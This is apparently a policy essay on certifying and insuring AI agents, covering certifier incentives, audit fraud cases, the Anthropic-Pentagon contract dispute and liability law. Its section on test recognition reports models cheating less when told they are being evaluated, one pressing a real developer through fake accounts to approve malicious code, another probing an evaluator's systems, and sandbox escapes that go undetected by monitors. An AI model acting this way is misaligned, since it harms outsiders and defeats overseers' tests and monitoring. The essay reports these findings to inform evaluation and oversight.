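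A certificate requirement can also cost the buyer money. Suppose it cuts the furniture retailer's bidders from five to two, and the lowest price rises by $30,000. If the certified agent saves the retailer only $20,000 in losses, the retailer is $10,000 worse off, though its customers may be safer. Small suppliers are also not necessarily riskier. A start-up with one agent and narrow permissions could be much safer than a large company with 40 agents, even if the large company has a compliance department.

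Buyers can make a requirement less expensive without dropping it. An agent that only tells customers the shop's opening hours needs less evidence than one that issues refunds. The retailer could also accept a start-up's test results and a successful trial if the start-up agrees to get the certificate within nine months. CMMC has a similar allowance. A firm that scores at least 88 out of 110 at the middle level usually has 180 days to fix the remaining faults, provided they are not among the most serious.

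Tomei and colleagues suggest another approach, taken from American medical device regulation. A manufacturer can get approval faster by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This shortcut would be risky for agents, because two agents built on the same model can have very different permissions, which a buyer would also have to compare.

### A buyer that wants fewer restrictions

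In 2026 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its buying power to demand fewer safeguards, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that powerful buyers want more. The main record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It also held the highest federal security authorisations for cloud services handling unclassified data and had an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the defence department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

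In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He told the company that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

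Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and the department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked how this would affect them. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

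Two courts have since ruled differently. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but also wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That decision leaves Anthropic shut out of military contracts.

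On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

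The department has a serious argument that an army cannot plan around a tool that might refuse an order. The appeals court's majority accepted that overly restricted models could shut down and cause an operation to fail. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may turn down the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. A smaller problem of this kind had occurred in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

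The evidence before Judge Lin weakens the argument as it applies to Anthropic's two restrictions. They existed only in the contract, and no one disputed that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, or alter a model or shut it down once the department had it. The department and its cloud suppliers also tested each new model before using it. If the department simply disliked the terms, it could have bought from someone else, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

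Anthropic's security credentials did not protect it, because the disagreement was over who decides how the department may use the model, which no certificate settles. The two restrictions also mainly protect people outside the contract, such as Americans whose data an agency might collect, or civilians whom an autonomous weapon might mistake for soldiers. A buyer suffers little from those harms, so it has little commercial reason to pay for a safeguard against them and may pay to have it removed.

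Competition among suppliers makes such restrictions harder to keep. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. A supplier can still refuse, as Anthropic did, if it can afford to lose the customer. Hegseth's order to contractors would have made refusing much more expensive, because Anthropic would also have lost private customers that sell to the military. Judge Lin found that he had no authority to issue the order. But the designation that survived still worries other suppliers. The trade association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

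## When a certificate can be trusted

An insurer that gives a discount for a certificate and a buyer that demands one both rely on a certifier that neither of them hired. They have good reason to rely on it if certified agents cause smaller losses than similar uncertified agents. For that difference to last, someone must be able to catch and punish a certifier that passes bad agents, and getting a bad agent certified must be expensive.

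A certifier might pass a bad agent to keep a customer, or run an honest test that measures the wrong thing. An agent might also behave well in the test but badly once deployed.

### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

AIUC wrote AIUC-1, tests and certifies agents against it, and arranges insurance for the companies that pass. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC tests strictly, it could lose a certification customer now and an insurance customer later.

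Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. Paying for ratings this way contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes Moody's ratings as one of the models for the standard. The article summarizes an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist.

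A company seeking a certificate chooses its own auditor. Schellman stresses that it only assesses companies and doesn't advise them, so it has no consulting work to protect. But it wants customers to return next year, and it needs to keep its accreditation from AIUC.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. Kvist told Fortune (2025) more generally that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". Whether this answers the criticism depends on who pays the claims.

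AIUC mostly doesn't pay the claims on the policies it sells. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, media reports indicate that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs, prices and sells the policies on behalf of a licensed partner, which pays the claims. Reports have named Beazley as one such partner. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums and may earn more if claims are low. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in this market, but TBPN Digest also describes traditional insurers as backing the ElevenLabs policy.

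Suppose AIUC gets 20% of each premium, plus a bonus of 10% of the insurer's profit on all the policies AIUC sells. A company with a risky agent pays a $60,000 premium and has a 10% chance of a $1 million claim. AIUC earns $12,000 in commission. The insurer keeps $48,000 and expects to pay $100,000 in claims, so the policy cuts its expected profit by $52,000 and AIUC's expected bonus by $5,200. AIUC still expects to gain $6,800 by certifying the agent, before any fee for the certificate. With a 25% bonus, it would expect to lose $1,000.

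AIUC's actual terms may be stricter or looser than these. AIUC could also lose more than a bonus, because an insurer that kept losing money on certified agents would end the partnership. That is a serious deterrent, but it might take years of claims to have an effect. AIUC also sells certification and insurance separately. If a certified company buys no insurance through AIUC, that company's losses can hurt AIUC's reputation but not its commissions.

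The founders' reply is therefore only partly right. The partner insurer has a much stronger reason to want accurate tests, so buyers would be more reassured if it checked some of AIUC's results itself.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how certifiers respond to incentives comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms to measure their pollution.

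The scheme's rules included good safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Yet auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the measurements cost, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

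All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. For a random half of them, the researchers changed the scheme in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
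4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Plants under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

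Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Because the researchers tested the four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one helped. Other evidence in the paper suggests that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own. Agents are harder to recheck than factories. A second technician can measure the same pollutant in the same place two weeks later, but by then an agent may be running on a different model.

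### Website trust seals

A certifier can also do harm without falsifying anything. In the 2000s, organisations such as TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the seals were informative, meaning that sites with a seal were safer on average than sites without one.

Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, in a sample of more than 500,000 websites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each site's forms and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and check for spyware.

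An insurer that gave a discount for TRUSTe's seal would have attracted worse customers. Bad sites had a lot to gain from looking safe, and the seal was easy to get. Some of TRUSTe's requirements, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails, only repeated existing law. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to demand a change from a member.

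TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Part of the disagreement was over what the seal meant. TRUSTe checked privacy practices, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. Visitors were still wrong to take the seal as a sign of general good conduct.

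A rival certifier, BBBOnline, did somewhat better. It also took fees from the sites it certified, but its requirements were stricter, and Edelman found that its seal had some positive value. A certifier can therefore still be useful when the companies it certifies pay it.

Edelman also explained that a bad seal can survive if the scheme's first members are trustworthy. They earn it a good reputation, which worse companies can then exploit until the public catches on. AIUC-1's first customers may likewise be unusually careful, so low losses among them would be a poor guide to losses among the companies that join once buyers start demanding the certificate.

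### The Delve allegations

DeepDelver's *Delve*, an anonymous newsletter post from March 2026, makes a more serious accusation against Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies get SOC 2 reports and certificates under ISO 27001, an information security standard. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the post alleges that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. The post also alleges that customers' public security pages listed measures the customers had never put in place.

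The accusation relies heavily on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. According to DevelopmentCorporate, DeepDelver found identical passages, including the same grammatical errors, in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* adds that the drafts contained pre-written conclusions, and that some customers paid only $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of certifications.

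Delve denied generating the reports, and its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations misleading. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* says a Delve employee gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos on 28 March. Captain Compliance reports that Delve has since left the start-up programme Y Combinator.

The identical passages are weak evidence of fraud, because auditors often reuse templates. Conclusions written before an auditor had seen any evidence would be much more serious, but the leaked reports were drafts, and an auditor could have changed them before signing. The low price is a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat, but software can also make an honest audit cheaper. Most of the detail comes from one anonymous writer and from companies with something to sell, so the case is better evidence of how such a fraud could work than of what Delve did.

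IANS warns that companies that relied on the reports may be liable if the reports were false. Chio (2026) argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the case reveals a gap between what a report describes and what happens inside a supplier. An AIUC-1 certificate is partly protected against this because AIUC tests the agent itself instead of only reading documents about it. But a company could still fabricate evidence for the requirements that auditors check on paper.

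### Models that recognise a test

An honest, well-paid tester can still get the wrong answer if the agent behaves differently when it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives reason to worry about this. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

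That is strong evidence that the model questioned whether the test was ordinary work, but not that it concluded it was being tested or behaved differently as a result. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model has the same thought during real work. The thought would be an excellent way to tell tests from real work if it occurred in 5% of real tasks, but would hardly help if it occurred in 90%.

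There is better evidence that a related model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, changes its behaviour when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

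If real customers' tasks resembled the version without the added line, an insurer that used the 7% figure would charge about a fifth of the right price. But peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, the comparison used only one task, and cheating on a coding problem is not the same as causing an insured loss.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they know they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's, Anthropic's analysis linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. An insurer would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a test score.

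A model that knows it is being tested does not always behave better. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's earlier Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

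One recommendation is to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the agent thought the situation wasn't real. An insurer should therefore give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one, since an agent that suspects it is being tested may hide bad behaviour but has little reason to hide good behaviour.

Improvement between versions is also hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have detected that they were being evaluated. A falling failure rate justifies a lower premium only if better training caused it.

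More realistic tests make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often than in an existing open-source tool. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that inconsistent data or odd responses from a tool can reveal a test. A model could easily recognise a planted instruction in an invoice, for example, if the supplier appeared nowhere else in the accounts. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, so that it does not depend on fixed tests alone.

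### Training to the test, and changes afterwards

A developer can also improve an agent's score without making it much safer. Suppose an agent fails 2% of a test's 5,000 known scenarios and 2% of unfamiliar ones. Engineers study the failures and write rules to prevent them. The agent now fails only 0.1% of the known scenarios, but still fails 1.8% of the unfamiliar ones. Judging by its score, the agent is 20 times safer, but its failure rate in unfamiliar scenarios has fallen by only a tenth.

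The certifier can detect this by keeping some scenarios secret. AIUC adds new scenarios every quarter, which helps, but each scenario becomes less useful once a customer has seen it.

Fable 5.2's results show a similar pattern, whatever the cause. It cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it also exploited a flaw in an ordinary coding test, and peralice judged that it lied and exaggerated about as much as Opus 5.5. An insurer that looked only at the benchmark would have given Fable 5.2 too large a discount.

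Some models attack the test itself. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. A certifier therefore needs to check how an agent passed, as well as whether it did.

A new model or tool can make a certification result out of date before the next quarterly test. Zeltser warns that an audit report probably doesn't cover what the buyer will use if it gives its scope only as "the agent", without naming the tools, model versions and data. Mindgard found no published AIUC procedure for repairs or a grace period after a failed quarterly test, so a buyer can't tell how long a failing agent might keep its certificate.

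### Making certifiers more reliable

**Random assignment** of auditors would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. AIUC-1 could adopt it for the document audit as more auditing firms join. BSI, an established British certifier, now offers certification too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Auditors would need to understand the type of agent they audit, so the draw might have to be among three or four specialists. Random assignment would not help with the technical tests while AIUC runs all of them.

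Trout and colleagues want advisory bodies outside AIUC to build programmes for accrediting third-party AI auditors. That would be better than AIUC accrediting its own, but Gujarat's regulator also certified its auditors, and many of them still filed false reports. Accreditation does little unless someone checks the auditors' work and removes those who do it badly.

Surprise retests can deter auditors from passing bad agents. Suppose an auditor gains $20,000 in repeat business by passing a bad agent, and an independent tester retests one in five audited agents. If every retest of a bad agent exposed it, a fine of just over $100,000 would make cheating unprofitable. But a retest of 5,000 tasks has only a 22% chance of catching an agent that fails once in 20,000 tasks, so the fine would have to exceed $450,000.

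Such a fine could also punish an honest auditor for bad luck. Judging auditors on many rechecks would be fairer. If one failure in 20,000 is acceptable, about 11 of 50 rechecks should find a failure by chance, so an auditor with 30 would need to explain the excess.

Retests could also draw on records of real work, where an agent has less reason to suspect a test. But those records are becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, it succeeded 45% of the time without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards,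 and it still considers monitoring useful.

**Published failure rates** would help most if they covered what happens after certification. A high rejection rate may mean that the test is hard or that the applicants are bad, and TRUSTe's 12% rejection rate did not rule out certified sites being worse than uncertified ones. A certifier should also publish how many certificates it has suspended and how often certified agents cause losses compared with uncertified agents doing similar work.

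**Sharing losses** gives the certifier a direct reason to be accurate. In the earlier example, AIUC gained $6,800 by certifying a risky agent. If it also had to pay 20% of each claim, its expected share would be $20,000, and it would lose money by certifying the agent. But a certifier's share of claims could exceed what it can pay. If 400 certified companies each had a $1 million claim from the same faulty model, AIUC would owe $80 million, more than five times the $15 million it raised from its first investors. Sharing losses would also give AIUC a reason to dispute valid claims.

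AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to American proposals under which developers would typically choose and pay their own private verifiers. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that the insurers judging the risk have their own money at stake. An insurer also has more capital than a start-up certifier. It could hire the tester itself, and would have little reason to want a flattering result.

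These remedies all make certification stricter, but a company that dislikes them can look for an easier certificate. Gujarat's plants could not do that, because the law required the audit. An insurer can refuse to recognise easy certificates, but competition may make that difficult, as it did when cyber insurers wanted to require basic controls.

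## What older industries show, and what the law has to supply

Insurers and certifiers have worked on dangerous technologies for more than a century, and several of those technologies became much safer. But engineers also improved the products and governments tightened the rules over the same years, so the safety gains alone do not show that insurers or standards were responsible.

### Wiring, cars, anaesthesia and reactors

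Electric lighting was still new and dangerous when Chicago held its world's fair in 1893. William Henry Merrill Jr., an electrical engineer, inspected many of the fair's installations, and the fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) grew out of that work the next year. Insurers and retailers came to expect UL's mark although no law required it, and electrical codes later began to require certified products.

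Trout and colleagues give a modern example, the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects sparking in a damaged wire. UL introduced a standard for the device in 1996, and the US electrical code required the device from 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, even though the number of American households grew by almost 30%.

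It is unclear how much of that drop the device caused. The code at first required it only for bedrooms in new homes, and most houses standing in 2019 predated the rule. Other kinds of home fire also became rarer. The case is therefore weak evidence of how many fires the standard prevented, though it is good evidence that a private standard can become a legal requirement within three years.

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in 2010–2016 models than in 1995–1999 models, and they credit much of the improvement to redesigns that the ratings prompted. This is plausible because a manufacturer can strengthen the part that the test strains. But the federal government tightened its roof-strength rule in 2009, the year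 the institute began rating roofs, so the two effects are hard to separate. The ratings worked mainly through car buyers, who could compare cars, and much less through premiums.

In anaesthesia, insurers contributed information about accidents. When malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded by collecting confidential files on settled claims and looking for common causes. They turned the findings into recommended practices, and anaesthetists who adopted them got 15% to 25% off their premiums. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

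Hospitals also bought new monitoring equipment in the 1980s. A pulse oximeter measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, and a capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in each breath, which shows whether the breathing tube is in the right place. These devices might have saved lives without any help from insurers, but the recommended practices included monitoring, so the discounts gave anaesthetists a reason to adopt it.

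Even the effect of the monitors is hard to prove. A Danish trial published in 1993 randomly assigned about 20,800 patients to surgery with or without pulse oximetry and did not find fewer deaths with it. But at one anaesthetic death per 10,000 patients, each group would have had only about one such death, so the trial was far too small to detect a difference. The claims project probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the tenfold fall it caused.

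Nuclear operators had a more direct financial motive. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they realised how much uninsured damage an accident could do to their own plants. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants, accredit training and share incident data. The operators' mutual insurer gives premium discounts for good results. Serious accidents then became much rarer.

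The insurers seem able to tell safe plants from risky ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the surcharges liability insurers set after inspections correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with the institute's mostly confidential safety index. But this correlation doesn't show that the surcharges made any plant safer. The federal regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and every operator had reason to fear that another accident would turn the public against the whole industry.

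In all four industries, a shared organisation did much of the safety work, because safety research can save an industry far more than it saves any one insurer. Suppose a $1 million study would find a safeguard that cuts the industry's claims by $10 million. An insurer with 5% of the market would save $500,000, so it would lose money by funding the study alone, while its rivals would benefit without paying. If all the insurers split the cost by market share, this insurer would pay $50,000 for the same saving.

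### Fuel tanks and monitored drivers

Cause is easier to establish when the type of insurance changes and little else does. The best example cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is a 2011 study of underground fuel tanks by Yin, Kunreuther and White. A US state had run a public fund that paid for cleaning up leaks without charging risky stations more. After the state closed the fund, station owners had to buy private insurance, with premiums based on risk, and the frequency of leaks fell by more than 20%.

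The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it is evidence for pricing by risk rather than for insurance in general. Tank insurance is also much easier to price than agent insurance, because an insurer can check a tank's age, material and leak detector.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that, in a study of American drivers, those who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average and became 30% safer after enrolling. An insurer that monitors AI agents might likewise attract careful firms and make them more careful.

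Insurance can also make people less careful. The same paper cites strong evidence that the spread of car insurance created moral hazard, and studies in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution had little benefit or made pollution worse. Insurance against rare disasters such as oil spills worked better, perhaps because one large claim gives an insurer more reason to inspect than many small ones. Wrong refunds issued by an AI agent seem closer to minor pollution, because each claim would be small.

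### What went wrong in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents, and the least encouraging. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the market grow. It hoped that insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, then give discounts to customers who used them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that the market grew but did little to improve security.

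One obstacle was that firms kept quiet about most attacks unless a law required them to report. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* why even insurers' own claims files have gaps. Insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation after an attack, and the lawyers sometimes do not want a record of which safeguards were in place, because someone suing the customer could use it. An insurer with thousands of claims may therefore be unable to check whether firms with a particular safeguard had fewer claims.

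Insurers also had trouble assessing customers. A firm could truthfully say on a questionnaire that it used multi-factor authentication while leaving it off for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security paid about the same as before.

Insurers demanded minimum safeguards only after ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020 and they had doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. They deserve some of the credit, but governments and software companies were also promoting it.

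Cyber insurance also pays for only a small part of the damage. According to Trout and colleagues, it covers 28% of an insured firm's losses in an average breach, and between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. If a safeguard prevents $100,000 of a firm's losses and the insurer would have paid 28% of them, the insurer saves $28,000 and would not offer a larger discount than that, even if it could measure the risk perfectly.

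The insurers themselves have mostly done well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion, but they spent only 32.4% of that year's premiums on claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes the later losses largely to the pandemic, when staff suddenly began working from home. Schwarcz and Wolff see those losses as a sign of how little insurers knew about ransomware. On either view, an insurer can make money by pricing the average risk correctly, without knowing which of its customers are careful.

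### Whether insurers can act as regulators

Scholars were debating whether insurance can substitute for regulation long before AI agents existed. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the optimistic case in *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a short Cato Institute version of their 2012 article. They argue that once a customer has paid the premium, every accident the insurer prevents adds to its profit. An insurer that finds a cheap safeguard can require it, charge less and win customers. An insurer also loses money if it misjudges a risk, whereas a government agency does not.

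They also think a price is more flexible than a rule. Suppose a safeguard earns a $10,000 discount. A firm that can install it for $4,000 will do so, and one that would have to spend $30,000 will not. A regulator would have to require it of both firms or neither.

Insurers can even encourage safeguards that mainly help other people. Ben-Shahar and Logue's example is Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other cars. That doesn't benefit the owner, but it does benefit an insurer that covers many of those cars, and discounts for Lojack are often 20%.

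Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, the leading sceptics, reply that insurers mostly offset extra risk that insurance itself creates. Suppose an uninsured firm has a 1% annual chance of an accident, which rises to 1.5% once it has insurance and takes less care. The insurer's inspections then cut the chance to 1.2%, which is still higher than it was without insurance. To show that insurers regulate risk, supporters need cases where firms are safer with insurance than without it, but most historical examples lack a comparison with uninsured firms.

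*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts this test but argues that insurers can sometimes pass it. An uninsured firm may take too little care because it is racing a competitor, because its founders are overconfident, or because it could not pay for a disaster anyway. An insurer that corrects those problems can bring the risk below what it was without insurance. The paper predicts the largest reductions for catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, since customers already punish a product that often fails them.

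Schwarcz and Wolff apply the sceptical view to AI. They expect insurers to lack data on agents' failures and engineers who can assess a system, and they expect customers to prefer insurers with shorter questionnaires. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work best. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want laws that require reporting, audits and tests, although they concede that regulators will have many of the same problems. They make an exception for crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to support good predictions.

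There are two good replies. Even a crude premium rises with the scale of a firm's operations, so it discourages firms from using a dangerous technology too widely, though it does not reward them for using it carefully. An insurer can also test an agent thousands of times before selling a policy, which is much harder to do with a company's whole computer network. Competition could still stop insurers from requiring such tests.

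Insurers can also influence what firms do by refusing coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in America, and describes it as "regulating by withdrawal". An exclusion may deter a firm from using an agent, but it doesn't show the firm how to make the agent safer.

### Negligence and strict liability

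An insurer charges only for losses it might have to pay, and the law decides who pays when an agent harms outsiders. A comment in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that insurance will probably not make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the companies are also liable for it.

In most accident cases the rule is negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula in 1947. A firm is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

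B < P × L

For a particular safeguard, P should be the amount by which it would lower the probability of harm. Suppose an agent has a 1% annual chance of doing $500,000 of damage to outsiders. A confirmation step costs $2,000 a year and lowers the chance to 0.1%. The step prevents an expected $4,500 of damage a year, so a firm without it is negligent. Having a person review every command would cost another $60,000 a year and lower the chance to 0.01%. That would prevent only another $450 of expected damage a year, so a firm can reasonably do without it.

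A firm with the confirmation step then owes nothing when its agent causes damage, and outsiders bear the remaining $500 a year. Under strict liability, the firm would pay that $500 too, because it is liable for the harm it causes however careful it was. It would choose the same safeguards under either rule. But if the agent added only $300 a year to its profits, the firm would have a reason to stop using it under strict liability and not under negligence.

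Courts applying negligence law to agents also have to judge what care was reasonable, often without reliable data on how often agents fail. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look for guidance in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework more than in ISO/IEC 42001, because in cybersecurity cases they have preferred a free government framework to an ISO standard. A certificate alone would almost never decide a case, though the records behind it could help a careful firm defend itself. A widely used standard would also make rulings more predictable, which matters to insurers because one surprising judgment can raise expected claims on every policy they have sold.

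Under negligence law, an insurer can reduce its payments by preventing accidents or by helping customers avoid blame. In cyber insurance, it was often easier to use lawyers to limit blame than to prevent incidents. Strict liability leaves less room for dispute, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours clear, strict liability partly because it makes prevention the better investment.

The case for strict liability is weaker when the victim could have prevented the loss more cheaply. A business that keeps no backups should perhaps bear some of the cost when a supplier's agent deletes its data. Strict liability can also discourage useful agents whose benefits go mostly to people other than the firm that pays for the harm.

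Both rules can leave victims to bear their own financial losses. American courts usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial harm, so a renter who lost only money when PocketOS's bookings disappeared would have little chance of recovering it from Anysphere. Contracts between businesses can shift or cap much of the remaining liability.

### Companies that cannot pay

Liability cannot take more from a company than it has. Suppose a small agent developer has $5 million in assets and a 1% annual chance of doing $50 million of harm. If that harm occurs, the victims get a tenth of what they are owed. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $50,000. If a safeguard costs $100,000 a year and halves the risk, it prevents $250,000 of expected harm each year but saves the owners only $25,000, so they have no financial reason to buy it.

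The law could require the developer to carry $50 million of insurance. Ignoring the insurer's costs, the premium would be $500,000. If the insurer can check the safeguard, installing it cuts the premium to $250,000, so the developer will spend the $100,000. But if the insurer sets premiums by revenue, installing the safeguard doesn't lower the premium, and because the insurance also protects the owners' $5 million, they have less reason to take care than before. Compulsory insurance would still pay the victims, and it would stop a developer from running an agent that earns less than the premium.

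American employers face strict liability for workplace injuries, which means they pay whoever was at fault, and states require them to insure. Ben-Shahar and Logue report direct evidence that premiums based on a firm's own accident record have improved safety, especially at large firms. Small firms have too few accidents for insurers to learn much from their records, and many firms with AI agents will have the same problem.

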